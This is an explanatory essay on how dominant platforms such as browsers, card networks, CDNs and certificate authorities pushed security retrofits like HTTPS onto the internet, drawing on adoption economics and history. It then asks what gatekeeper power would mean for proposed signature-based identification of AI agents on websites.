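# Dominant platforms as enforcers of internet security upgrades, and what this means for AI agent identity

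## Security retrofits and the companies that can enforce them

A security retrofit is a security feature that engineers add to a protocol or system already in wide use. The best-known example is the encryption of web pages. Other retrofits let a mail server check where a message came from, or hide from onlookers which websites a person looks up. Several retrofits spread very slowly at first because they do little for the first people who install them. Pressure from a few gatekeepers often ended the delay. Gatekeepers are companies that can cut others off from a large share of their audience by refusing their traffic, certificates or software.

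Engineers are now working on another such retrofit that would let AI agents, programs that act on websites for their users, prove who runs them. The earlier cases are the best available guide to whether it will also depend on a few companies, and to how much control over agents those companies would gain.

### Why early protocols did not check who was speaking

The usual explanation for the early internet's weak security is that the researchers on the ARPANET, the US Defense Department network from which the internet grew, were a small community and expected no attackers among themselves. The engineer Paul Vixie recalled in Axios' *We built the internet to be insecure* (2018) that he and his colleagues built every application as if for "a boy in a plastic bubble". Bradley Fidler, a historian of the early internet, accepts this explanation in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us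 About Cybersecurity* (2019) but considers it incomplete, and other participants' recollections support his view.

Some early network designers knew about authentication but left it out. One of the three developers of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, writes in CircleID's *The Early History of Usenet, Part V* (2019) that they knew they would need authentication and had read about public-key cryptography in *Scientific American* in 1977, but did not add it. In public-key cryptography, the holder of a private key signs a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, gave haste as the reason for leaving security out, in an interview quoted in KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*. After five years of work, he wanted to see the system run and thought security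 was "retrofittable". The computer scientist Peter Denning told Xconomy that most people in the room opposed a proposal to build authentication into the networking rules because they did not want "caller ID" on the network.

These are recollections from decades later, and they give different reasons. *Cybersecurity governance* (2017), a historical study, adds an institutional reason: the Defense Department ran network security separately from network research and restricted it to military networks, so the absence of security from the early internet was "a necessary compromise". Still, in all the accounts, people had thought of the missing feature and either put it off or turned it down.

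When one mail server delivers an email to another, it gives its own name, the sender's address and the recipient's address, and then transmits the text. The receiving server can look up whether the recipient has a mailbox, but it has no way to check the sender in that exchange. In *RFC 5321*, a revision of the mail standard published 26 years after the original, Klensin (2008) still called such mail "inherently insecure", since even a fairly casual user could connect to a server and pass a message off as someone else's. Klensin thought real security required digital signatures on the messages themselves. Klensin also thought it largely misguided to stop people from entering addresses other than their own, because honest users do this too, for instance when an assistant writes on a manager's behalf.

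A retrofit therefore has to change both ends of a connection. The sender must attach a proof, and the receiver must run software that can check it. The hard part is deciding what the receiver should do when the proof is missing. If it accepts messages without proof, forgers can leave the proof out, but if it rejects them before most honest senders have upgraded, it throws away genuine mail. This creates a bootstrapping problem, in which nobody wants to adopt first because adopting is worthwhile only once others have done so.

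### Four kinds of gatekeeper

A browser maker can warn its users about a website or block it. The web's original protocol, HTTP, sends pages unencrypted; HTTPS is the encrypted version. For years Google's browser, Chrome, only labeled HTTP pages "Not Secure" in the address bar. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the label was weak because users can overlook it and it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. In October 2026 Google made Chrome warn every user before opening a public site without HTTPS. Users can click through, and Chrome does not repeat the warning for insecure sites they visit regularly.

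The timing of that change reflects the limits of a browser maker's power. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS made up about 30–45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% by about 2020, after which growth largely stopped. The Chrome team considered a stronger warning practical only once adoption had reached that level. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. In 2015 the same warning would have interrupted much of all browsing, and many users would presumably have turned it off or switched browsers. A gatekeeper's refusals annoy its own users, but less so as adoption rises.

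A mail provider can reject a message, or accept it and file it as spam. In the mail standard, Klensin treats the right to reject as well established, saying a server may refuse mail "for any operational or technical reason that makes sense" to its operator, but warns that too much selectiveness would threaten email's near-universal reach. A university department has the same right as a provider with hundreds of millions of mailboxes, but losing access to the provider's users would hurt a sender far more.

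A content delivery network (CDN) is a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. A website's owner points its domain name at the CDN's machines, so visitors' requests arrive there first. The CDN can answer a request from a stored copy, pass it to the site's server, or refuse it. The owner can usually adjust the rules, though an owner who hired a CDN to avoid this kind of work may well keep the defaults.

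A certificate authority (CA) is an organization that vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a given website. It can withhold a certificate or revoke one it has issued. On its own, this is the weakest of the four positions, because a site that one CA turns away can apply to another, and revocation has no effect on the many programs that do not check for it. CAs also depend on the large browser and operating system makers. Each maker runs a root program, a set of rules and a list that together determine which CAs its software trusts. In August 2020, the list in Mozilla's Firefox browser held 147 root certificates from 52 organizations.

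### One visit to an encrypted website

A certificate authority (CA) has the first chance to intervene, long before a customer opens a bank's website. The bank's staff create a pair of keys, keep the private one secret and send the public one to the CA with a request for a certificate. The CA checks that the applicant controls the bank's domain name, typically by having it answer an email or place a file on the site. If the CA refuses the request, the bank has no certificate to show a browser. For an ordinary certificate the CA checks only control of the domain, so the certificate is not evidence that the bank is solvent or honest.

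The customer's browser then looks up the domain name and opens a connection, trying HTTPS first. If the bank uses a CDN, one of the CDN's servers answers, and it can drop the connection immediately or refuse the page request that follows.

The server replies with its certificate, which contains the domain name, the public key, an expiry date and a CA's signature. A CA usually uses its most important key, the root key, to sign an intermediate certificate, and then uses the intermediate key to sign websites' certificates. The browser follows this chain upward, checking each signature, until it reaches a root certificate on its maker's trusted list. It also checks the certificates against a list of blocked ones that the maker sends out. The server meanwhile proves that it holds the private key by signing part of the exchange, which an impostor with only a copy of the certificate could not do.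 If every check passes, the two sides agree on a temporary encryption key and the browser loads the page. If a check fails, the customer sees a full-page warning instead.

The mail provider has no part in this. But if the bank then emails a confirmation, the customer's provider can reject it, and the bank's web certificate will not prevent that.

An incident in October 2026 showed how much security depends on the browser maker's lists. On October 17 a researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian CA, had generated the private keys of eight intermediate certificates with almost no randomness. Anyone could work out the keys and, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), forge certificates for any website. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and by 22:59 had blocked the certificates in Firefox, without users having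 to update or restart it, according to Dennis Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), an unsigned disclosure page, lists blocks by Chrome the same day, Apple on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20. eMudhra also revoked the certificates, but many other programs ignore revocations and stayed exposed until someone updated them.

Google's Chrome Root Program found eMudhra's answers about its handling of keys unconvincing. Its notice, *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, announced that Chrome would by default reject certificates under the company's remaining root if they first appeared in public certificate logs after November 16, 2026. Older certificates would continue to work. eMudhra had by then announced that it was leaving the global website-certificate business. Its customers had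 to find another certificate authority, though they had done nothing wrong and their own keys may have been sound.

Google can use the same power even when no CA has failed. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, December 3, 2026) announces that Chrome will stop trusting ECDSA P-256 CA keys from March 15, 2027, as part of a move toward cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Websites whose certificates depend on such a key have a little over three months from the announcement to replace them. If they don't, their visitors will get the full-page warning.

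### AI agents and the question of access

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act on websites or services for a user. It might compare fares, fill in a form or place an order. When a customer visits a bank's website, a certificate identifies the bank to the customer's browser, but the bank knows almost nothing about the visitor until the customer logs in. Agents make this imbalance a bigger problem. An agent often runs an ordinary browser in the background, so its requests can look like a person's, and the party responsible for its conduct may be a company the website's operator has never heard of.

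The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up the problem in *Web Bot Auth* (2025), the charter of a new working group. According to the charter, websites want to manage their resources and control access, and may want to serve automated visitors differently from people. Sites do not want to admit impostors, and operators of well-behaved agents do not want to be blamed for agents that impersonate theirs.

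Existing ways of recognizing automated visitors are poor. *Web Bot Auth* (Nottingham, 2025), the proposal for the working group, lists the common ones, which rely mainly on the visitor's network address and the User-Agent header, a line in each request where software describes itself. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that anyone can copy that line. Network addresses can also mislead, because many agents run on machines rented from cloud companies, and the address belongs to the cloud company. An agent's operator could instead share a secret password with each website, but doing this for every website would be impractical.

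Meunier, of the CDN company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, propose a message signature instead. This is a cryptographic mark on a web request that shows which key holder sent it and that the signed parts are unaltered. The agent's operator publishes its public key at a web address, and the website fetches the key and checks the mark. Like the bank's certificate, a valid signature has limits. It ties the request to a web address but does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request.

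The draft standard leaves those judgments to each website. The IETF has put rating agents' reputations outside the working group's remit and instructed the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". However, the draft also allows a website to delegate signature checking to an intermediary in front of it, such as a CDN, and one intermediary can check signatures for many sites. A site that delegates the checking may, for convenience, delegate the judgments too. That would be a step toward centralization, in which one or a few entities control an internet function.

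A company with the power to get a security retrofit adopted does not necessarily decide who takes part. Google uses Chrome to press every public website to have a certificate, but it does not choose the websites, because a trusted certificate for a public site is free and easy to get, as Thompson and colleagues note. Google does choose which certificate authorities Chrome trusts, admitting and removing them one by one under rules it writes. A gatekeeper that required AI agents to sign their requests could follow either model, accepting any operator with a valid key or only the operators on its own list.

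## Why retrofits stalled without an enforcer, 1994 to 2006

By the early 2000s, engineers had designed secure versions of several basic internet protocols, but most of the internet still used the insecure ones. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) explained the delay with an economic model in which each user waits for others to adopt first. With a small addition, the model also gives a rough idea of how large a gatekeeper must be for its refusals to make users stop waiting.

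### Why users wait

User i, who may be a person or an organization, pays a fixed cost c_i to install a security feature. The benefit, b_i(A), depends on A, the set of users who have installed it. User i adopts when b_i(A) is greater than c_i. Ozment and Schechter assume that the benefit never falls as the set grows, because a secure communication tool is usually worth more when more people can use it with you.

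Because adoption happens in some order, the first adopter must gain from having the feature alone, the second from being one of two, and so on. If the feature does nothing for a lone user, nobody starts, even when everyone would be better off if everyone had it. Ozment and Schechter also assume that users can install the feature instantly and lose nothing by being late, so it makes sense to wait. Both assumptions are roughly true of a service that a provider can switch on.

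The tipping point is the share of adopters above which the benefit exceeds the cost, so that adoption continues without a push. Its position depends on how fast the benefit grows. Metcalfe's law, a common rule of thumb, assumes that every new member adds the same value for each existing one. Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly argued that the returns diminish, since people care more about reaching some members of a network than others. Ozment and Schechter follow Odlyzko and Tilly and write the benefit as

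B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1.

Here x is the fraction of users who have adopted, and M is the benefit to each user when everyone has adopted. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens.

Some economists expect fewer stalls than this. In an earlier model by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, each firm acts on what it expects others to do rather than what they have already done. If the firms are alike and all know it, they always move to the better standard. Only incomplete information can hold them back. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that private bargains or government action can usually solve the problem, for example when those who gain from a change pay those who lose. Ozment and Schechter doubt that such payments would work here, because the gains are often spread over many users.

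Email administrators later described something close to the waiting in the model. In *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, Hu, Peng and Wang (2017) asked them about standards that let a domain's owner publish records that other mail servers can check messages against. One of these standards, SPF, lets the owner list the machines allowed to send the domain's mail. Two administrators said that domains without such records generally faced no penalty, and one of them added that too few others had adopted the standards to make the work worthwhile.

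Publishing a record mostly protects other providers' customers, while checking incoming mail protects a provider's own. This difference also came up in the interviews, and a single benefit curve doesn't capture it. One administrator said, "I am not motivated to set up SPF," but wanted the people writing to the provider's customers to set it up. Of the eight mail services that Hu and colleagues could measure, seven ran all three standard checks on incoming mail, but only three published both of the records that the researchers could look up. The researchers contacted the administrators of 4,000 popular domains and got nine participants, so the interviews illustrate this reasoning but don't establish how common it was.

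### Unsigned messages

Authentication is even harder to start because receivers must decide what to do with messages that carry no proof of who sent them. In Ozment and Schechter's example, Bob has begun checking signatures and receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. He should reject it if she signs all her mail, but not if she has never signed anything, and he can't tell from the message which is the case.

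Checking signatures is nearly pointless if Bob still accepts all unsigned mail, so adopting means losing mail from honest people who don't sign. That loss is greatest at the beginning, when almost nobody signs, and shrinks as adoption spreads. It adds to the ordinary burden of installing the software, so an authentication feature has a higher tipping point than a feature that does not force this choice.

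Bob's problem would go away if he had a trustworthy way to find out whether Alice signs all her mail. He could phone her, but the internet had no general way to look this up. A website that receives an unsigned request today is in a similar, perhaps worse, position. The visitor could be an impostor, an honest AI agent whose operator hasn't started signing requests, or a person with an ordinary browser, who has no reason to sign anything.

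### Six remedies

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to overcome a bootstrapping problem, including global mandates, partial mandates and bundling. A global mandate penalizes everyone who doesn't adopt the security feature, for instance with fines. If the feature has no value for the first adopter, the penalty has to exceed the full cost of adopting. A partial mandate covers only enough users to reach the tipping point, after which the others should adopt voluntarily. Governments can impose one on their own agencies and on the companies that do business with them. Bundling combines the security feature with something else that early adopters want.

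Subnetwork adoption works when one organization is large enough to get most of the benefit internally. Companies bought their first fax machines to connect their own offices, and only later used them to reach everyone else. With coordination, separate organizations agree to adopt together, but someone has to recruit the partners, draft the agreement and perhaps enforce it. A subsidy can lower the cost of adoption through tax breaks for adopters or public funding for free software.

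In 2006, Ozment and Schechter ruled out a global mandate for internet security upgrades. The US government had no power to impose one abroad, and its strategy for securing the internet relied mainly on the market. But a gatekeeper whose software or service people use worldwide can come close to imposing a global mandate without government authority.

### A worked example with a gatekeeper

To estimate how large such a company would have to be, the example below uses Ozment and Schechter's benefit curve, with invented numbers and a gatekeeper added to their model. Suppose the feature is worth 3 to each user once everyone has it (M = 3) and costs 2 to install, which makes Q about 19.1. Without a gatekeeper, a user adopts when ln(1 + 19.1x) is greater than 2, which happens once x, the share of users who already have the feature, passes about 33%. Below that share nobody adopts, even though everyone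 would gain 1 from universal adoption.

Now suppose a gatekeeper carries a share g of all traffic and cuts off everyone who has not adopted. If all traffic is worth 10 to a user, a user who is cut off loses 10g. A user now adopts when B(x) is greater than 2 − 10g. The table gives the resulting tipping points. For comparison, its last column uses Metcalfe's assumption, which makes the benefit 3x.

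| Gatekeeper's share of traffic | Penalty for not adopting | Tipping point, diminishing returns | Tipping point, Metcalfe's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 18% | 50% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 9% | 33% |
| 15% | 1.5 | 3% | 17% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0% | 0% |

A gatekeeper with 5% of traffic cuts the tipping point from 33% to 18%. At 20%, the penalty alone covers the cost of adopting, so even the first user has reason to adopt. The two curves differ in between, but both give this 20% figure because it depends only on the cost of adopting divided by the cost of losing all traffic (2/10). Four companies with 5% each would have the same effect as one with 20% if they acted together. If the cost of adopting fell from 2 to 1, a 10% share would be enough.

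With the same numbers, authentication is much harder without outside pressure. If a share x of people sign their messages, a user who rejects all unsigned messages loses contact with everyone else, a loss of 10(1 − x). Adding this to the installation burden of 2 raises the tipping point from 33% to about 91%. That figure is as invented as the others, but it fits the Chrome team's decision to wait until HTTPS made up at least 95% of page visits before showing its warning to all users.

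### What the model leaves out

Ozment and Schechter draw their curves by treating all users as interchangeable, so that only the number of adopters matters. Real adopters differ enormously in size and influence. The smooth curves leave this out, although the general form of the model, b_i(A), allows for it because the benefit can depend on which users have adopted.

The benefit of security can also fall as others adopt it. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) models protection against viruses and worms that spread between machines. It found tipping points, but also free riders, who leave the expense to others. In some cases, a better security product led fewer people to adopt it. Anderson and Moore describe a similar problem with vaccination in *The Economics of Information Security*. Parents may skip a child's vaccine because other people's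 children have had theirs. Signatures and encrypted connections are less open to free riding, because users can't take part without installing them. For antivirus software, however, it would be a poor assumption that the benefit never falls as adoption grows.

The worked example also assumes that the gatekeeper's share stays fixed and that its refusals do it no harm, but refusals that annoy its users can shrink that share.

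The most serious omission is people who cannot comply. Ozment and Schechter discuss "losers", users who adopt even though it costs them more than they gain. They write that a planner who compels these users must either pay their costs or face their resistance. Users who can't adopt at all are worse off. Suppose the gatekeeper has 20% of traffic and a tenth of users can't install the feature. The remaining 90% each gain about 0.9, but each excluded user loses 2 for as long as the gatekeeper keeps up the penalty, no matter how many others adopt. Once the excluded share passes roughly a quarter, their losses outweigh the adopters' gains.

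Even careful administrators could be unable to comply. One university administrator told Hu and colleagues that departments in large, decentralized institutions often buy email-sending services without telling the central computing staff. The staff would have to find all of these services before enforcing a strict policy, which the administrator said was more work than many had time for. Other administrators had little control over their own domain's records because an outside company or another office managed them.

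### SSH, a retrofit that needed no gatekeeper

SSH (secure shell) lets a person log in to a distant computer and run commands on it over an encrypted connection. It replaced telnet and a few similar tools, which sent passwords that anyone listening on the network could read. Tatu Ylönen wrote it after an attacker collected passwords this way at his university, and released it in July 1995. *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets* (Rosasco and Larochelle, 2003) cites estimates of about 20,000 users by the end of that year and two million by the end of 2000.

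No large company forced the switch from telnet to SSH. In 2003, Microsoft still shipped Windows with a telnet program but no SSH program. Rosasco and Larochelle argue that SSH spread mainly because it hardly had a bootstrapping problem. People who log in to remote computers usually have accounts on only a few of them, often just one, so SSH is useful to them as soon as those machines support it, even if the rest of the internet doesn't.

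SSH was also easy to switch to. Its commands worked much like the ones they replaced, and it automatically displayed remote programs on the user's own screen, which users previously had to set up by hand in every session. System administrators had a strong reason to install it, because an attacker with one stolen password could often take over the whole machine, leaving them to clean up.

Ozment and Schechter call SSH an excellent example of subnetwork adoption, because an organization that switched got nearly the full benefit at once. Administrators could also require the switch by telling staff about it and then turning telnet off. SSH therefore had thousands of enforcers, each with authority over a small network. SSH also eased the problem of unsigned messages. Its programs record which servers have proved their identity and require them to prove it again on later connections, so only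 the first connection is exposed.

Secure file transfer did much worse than SSH, even though many of the same administrators were in charge of both. Several secure replacements for FTP, the standard way of moving files, were available by 2003, yet FTP remained in wide use. Rosasco and Larochelle point out that the replacements were often incompatible with one another, few had graphical programs for ordinary users, and none offered a convenience to match SSH's remote display. A stolen FTP password also tended to harm only its owner, so administrators had less reason to enforce a change, though they had the power to do so.

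### The card networks' mandate

Web users connect to far more servers than SSH users do, and most of those servers belong to strangers, so no administrator has authority over both the browser and the server. HTTPS also required a certificate, which cost between $20 and almost $1,000 in 2006, according to Ozment and Schechter, and encryption used a good deal of a server's computing power.

The credit card networks did have power over one group of websites, the shops that wanted to take cards. Ozment and Schechter report that Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, which they class as a partial mandate imposed by industry. Under instructions that Visa issued for its US security program, and that were in circulation by 2003, auditors had to check that "HTTPS" appeared in the browser's address line during a purchase and that the site never asked for card data when it was absent.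 The encryption had to be at least 128-bit. Merchants needed a compliance report to keep accepting Visa cards.

Visa made each merchant's bank financially responsible for the merchant's compliance, so the bank had its own reason to insist on it and Visa did not have to pursue every shop itself. Visa and Mastercard later aligned their separate programs in one standard. SC Media's *How Visa made a safer internet* reports that the standard included rules on encryption and that merchants with more than six million Visa transactions a year had to undergo an annual audit. Visa's auditors also had to watch administrators log in to a merchant's servers, to confirm that they used SSH or something equivalent and that telnet was unavailable.

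HTTPS became common among merchants and financial institutions and then stopped spreading. In early 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 server certificates in the world, compared with 40 million registered names in .com alone. That ratio, less than 1%, somewhat exaggerates the failure because many registered names have no real website. The mandate had reached the sites it covered, but the web was still nowhere near a tipping point. A site that took no cards faced no penalty, and a shop could comply by encrypting only the pages where customers entered card details.

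Even the sites that adopted HTTPS did not get its full benefit. Browsers still tried the unencrypted version first and could not securely determine which sites should offer the encrypted one. A shop typically accepted the insecure connection and redirected the customer to the secure page, and an attacker could interfere with the redirection. Customers were supposed to notice whether encryption was on, but Ozment and Schechter write that most people could not do this reliably. HTTPS became the norm for the rest of the web only later, when browser makers began to penalize sites without it and certificates became free.

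The card networks had earlier failed with a more ambitious scheme. Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), which Visa and Mastercard released in 1997, encrypted the order for the merchant and the card details for the merchant's bank, so the merchant never needed to see the card number. It also required the customer to sign the purchase. In theory, SET was much better than SSL, the encryption behind HTTPS, which protects card details only while they travel between the customer and the merchant.

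To attract merchants to SET, the networks promised to treat SET purchases like purchases in a store, which carried lower fees than orders over the telephone or through SSL. Roberts (1998), in *On your mark, get SET, wait!*, reported that Wal-Mart was ready to offer SET as soon as shoppers had the necessary software and certificates, but nobody had a convincing plan for distributing them. A single purchase could take up to 90 seconds, and products from different vendors failed to work together in a Chase Manhattan trial whose only shoppers were 25 of the bank's employees. "Our expectations were unrealistic," a senior Visa executive told Roberts. Meanwhile, SSL was already in use and had suffered no major breach.

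Jarupunphol and Mitchell, in *The Future of SET*, blamed much of SET's failure on the effort of setting it up. Every participant, including every shopper, needed a certificate and special software, whereas SSL was already built into browsers and shoppers had nothing to set up. They still believed in SET and suggested that governments or trade bodies might require it, but thought this unlikely. In June 2000, Visa announced both the data security standards for merchants and a US trial of a way to authenticate payments over SSL, according to Internet News' *Visa Launches Secure E-Commerce Initiative* (2000). In Europe, Visa kept SET but moved more of the work from shoppers' computers to servers.

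SET was far more expensive and complicated than HTTPS, so the networks' use of a discount for one and a requirement for the other may not fully explain why only HTTPS succeeded. SET also needed millions of cardholders to act, and a network that refused the cards of people without the right software would have lost business. The networks had the most power over merchants, and only merchants had to act to adopt HTTPS. Which party has to do the work also matters for Visa's current scheme for identifying AI agents that shop.

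### IPsec and DNSSEC

IPsec encrypts and authenticates any kind of internet traffic. Both ends need keys they trust, and creating and distributing those keys is expensive. Organizations therefore used IPsec mainly for virtual private networks, which connect employees to their employer's systems from outside. The employer gives its staff software that already contains the keys for one server. This works well, but it doesn't benefit anyone outside the organization. Ozment and Schechter conclude that it did not help IPsec spread elsewhere.

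In October 2006, Anderson and Moore count IPsec as a success alongside SSH because firms could adopt it one at a time for their own benefit. Both accounts are right about what happened but differ over what counts as success. IPsec solved a problem for individual employers, but it had made little progress in securing traffic between strangers, which its designers had also wanted. Firm-by-firm adoption was enough for SSH because people mostly log in to machines at organizations they already belong to.

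Ozment and Schechter placed their hopes in DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into network addresses. Each level of the directory signs the key of the level below, and a domain's owner signs the domain's own records. The signatures protect the addresses against tampering. They also offered a solution to Bob's problem with Alice, because a domain could publish a signed statement that all its mail carries signatures, or that its website always uses HTTPS. Recipients could then safely reject unauthenticated messages from that domain while still accepting mail from domains that had made no such promise, which would remove the 10(1 − x) from the worked example.

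But DNSSEC had a bootstrapping problem of its own. Signing a domain's records did little good until visitors' software checked the signatures, and software had little reason to check until many domains had signed. The companies that run top-level domains such as .com had little reason to go first. One study found that full deployment could double or triple the bandwidth they needed. VeriSign, which ran .com, would probably have needed more server memory. It also sold website certificates, which some researchers argued DNSSEC would compete with.

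The US government was funding free DNSSEC software and considering requiring some of its agencies to adopt DNSSEC. Ozment and Schechter expected that these measures, together with bundling, would be enough for DNSSEC to spread among those who would benefit from it, though they would not predict how quickly. A few months later, Anderson and Moore still listed DNSSEC among the secure protocols that existed but that people had yet to adopt.

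## How browsers and free certificates spread web encryption, 2011 to 2018

Three changes helped HTTPS spread from shops and banks to nearly the whole web. Browser makers penalized unencrypted websites, a new certificate authority gave certificates away, and hosting companies and content delivery networks switched encryption on for their customers. These changes overlapped and reinforced one another, so it is hard to say how much of the growth each one caused.

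### How far encryption had spread by 2017

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), by engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, gives a detailed count from the middle of this period. It combines usage statistics from Chrome and Firefox with scans of websites. The Chrome data covered billions of page loads, and the Firefox data came from the 0.7% of ordinary users who had agreed to share theirs.

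The share of the web that is encrypted depends on how it is measured. Felt and colleagues describe two people who search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and then read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so one page load in ten is encrypted. The other goes back to Google after each result, so about half are. The researchers therefore also measured how long people looked at each page. In February 2017, HTTPS accounted for 63% of page loads and 76% of viewing time among American users of Chrome on Windows. The figures were 36% and 52% in Japan, and 29% and 44% in South Korea.

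HTTPS covered a smaller share of websites than of browsing, because a few large sites receive a big part of all visits. Among 100 popular sites outside Google, the share that sent visitors to HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. In a list of about a million sites, most of them small, it rose only from 5% to 10% between April 2016 and February 2017, although 40% could serve an encrypted page if a browser asked for one. Felt and colleagues expected widespread adoption among small sites to take five more years unless a tool, a hosting service or a campaign brought a breakthrough. They thought the change would have to come at "points of centralization that can upgrade many sites at once", such as hosting companies.

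By October 2025, HTTPS use differed little between operating systems. Thompson and colleagues reported that Chrome used HTTPS for nearly 97% of page visits to public websites on Linux, 98% on Windows, and over 99% on Android and Mac.

### Penalties for unencrypted pages

Browser makers began by withholding features. Chrome and Firefox allowed only encrypted pages to use service workers, scripts that run in the background and can let a site work offline. In April 2016, Chrome also stopped giving unencrypted pages the user's location. The stated purpose was to keep attackers on the network from abusing powerful features. This kind of penalty affects only sites that want the feature and doesn't interrupt browsing with a warning. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among top sites partly to a desire for such features and partly to public demand for encryption, though they did not test either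 explanation.

Google also had power over websites through its search engine, which began giving encrypted sites a slight ranking advantage in 2014. The US government required HTTPS on federal websites, a partial mandate of the kind Ozment and Schechter had described.

In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning users who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. By 2018 they were marking HTTP sites in general as "not secure", as Mirian, Thompson and colleagues noted in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018). The browsers moved slowly partly because people may stop noticing a warning they see all the time. Meanwhile, Google was trying to make compliance easier. In her talk *Inside "MOAR TLS"* (2017), Emily Schechter, a product manager for Chrome (not the Schechter of the 2006 model), described a project to find and remove the main obstacles to HTTPS.

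Advertising was one of the biggest obstacles to HTTPS adoption, according to the security writer Scott Helme in *The Encrypted Web Is Coming*. When an encrypted page loads something over plain HTTP, browsers commonly downgrade the page's security indicator or block the unencrypted part. At first, these rules discouraged news sites from switching to HTTPS before their advertising suppliers did, because the sites could lose their ads.

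Chrome's latest default, in place since October 2026, is to ask all users before opening a public site without HTTPS. Private sites are exempt. Many home routers, for example, have a settings page at an address such as 192.168.0.1, which millions of other devices also use, so no CA can establish who owns it and issue a certificate. Thompson and colleagues made the exemption partly because only an attacker on the same local network can exploit these sites. Before the change, they also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. Many used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an encrypted page, too briefly for the old "Not Secure" label to appear.

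### Let's Encrypt and the cost of a certificate

In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities (CAs) charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain and $766 for one covering all of a domain's subdomains. These figures come from *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), an account by the founders of the free CA of the same name. The CA StartCom had offered free certificates for noncommercial use since 2011 but charged for revoking them.

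Certificates were also laborious to install and renew. An administrator had to request and install each one by hand, using obscure commands. In usability studies, installation often took more than an hour even when the CA issued the certificate immediately. The administrator had to repeat the process when the certificate expired, and about one trusted certificate in five lapsed before its owner renewed it.

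Let's Encrypt grew out of two projects, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the other at Mozilla. The projects merged in 2013 under a new nonprofit, which opened the service to the public in December 2015.

Let's Encrypt replaced the manual steps with an exchange between two programs. Software on the website's server creates a key pair and contacts the CA. The CA tells it to complete a challenge, such as placing a particular file at a particular address on the site, and to sign a random number with the new key. Once the CA has checked both, the software can request a certificate for the domain, install it and later renew it without anyone's help. The certificates last only 90 days, which encourages administrators to automate renewal.

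By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued over 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, and it had more valid certificates than all other trusted certificate authorities combined. Its operating costs for 2018 were about $3 million. But it ranked only fourth among authorities by number of connections made by users of Firefox's test version, because many of its certificates belonged to sites with few visitors.

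Most early users of Let's Encrypt seem to have been new to HTTPS. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2016) cites a calculation by J.C. Jones, a Mozilla engineer who had designed Let's Encrypt's infrastructure, that 90.4% of the domains using it had never had a web certificate before. But the number of certificates issued overstates the number in use. When Manousis and colleagues connected to the active domains that had obtained a Let's Encrypt certificate, only about half responded with a valid one. Some owners had apparently requested certificates out of curiosity.

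Let's Encrypt still needed browsers to trust its certificates. Buying an already trusted root key would have cost an estimated $1–8 million. Instead, the founders persuaded IdenTrust, an established certificate authority, to vouch for their certificates. By August 2018, all the major root programs had accepted Let's Encrypt's own root. Because Let's Encrypt is an American organization, it does not issue its free certificates to people and entities on a US sanctions list.

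### Hosts and CDNs that switched encryption on

A free certificate helps only if someone installs it. Owners of small websites often leave the installation to a hosting company, and Helme writes that many of these companies had always sold HTTPS as a premium extra.

Mirian and colleagues studied how sites that had adopted HTTPS differed from those that had not. They scanned a million sites on August 31, 2017, and found working HTTPS on 60% of the 10,000 most popular and 45% of the rest. The hosting company and the cost of a certificate helped predict whether a site used HTTPS, while the site's age, the date of its last update and its server software were of almost no use. To see what a small customer would experience, the researchers opened accounts with eight hosting providers, mostly in December 2017 and January 2018, and built websites on them.

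| Host or CDN | How a small customer got HTTPS | Less popular sites with working HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Automatically | 81% |
| Amazon | By setting it up | 60% |
| Google | Automatically on some services | 59% |
| DigitalOcean | By setting it up | 51% |
| OVH | Automatically | 49% |
| GoDaddy | On more expensive plans or for a fee | 24% |
| None (the owner ran the server) | By arranging everything | 25% |

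The top and bottom of the table suggest that defaults and fees matter a great deal, but the middle fits that pattern less well. OVH installed a free certificate automatically, yet its customers used HTTPS less than Amazon's, who had to set it up. OVH's default applied to new sites, so older ones may have lowered its figure. The comparison also can't show whether GoDaddy's customers would have used HTTPS more if they had moved to Cloudflare, because people who sign up with a CDN may already care more about security than those who buy a cheap website package.

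Still, a few companies could have made a large difference. Mirian and colleagues estimate that if the 20 largest providers had moved all their customers to HTTPS, adoption among less popular sites would have reached 69%. One executive's decision at such a company can move many thousands of sites to HTTPS, including sites whose owners have never heard of it.

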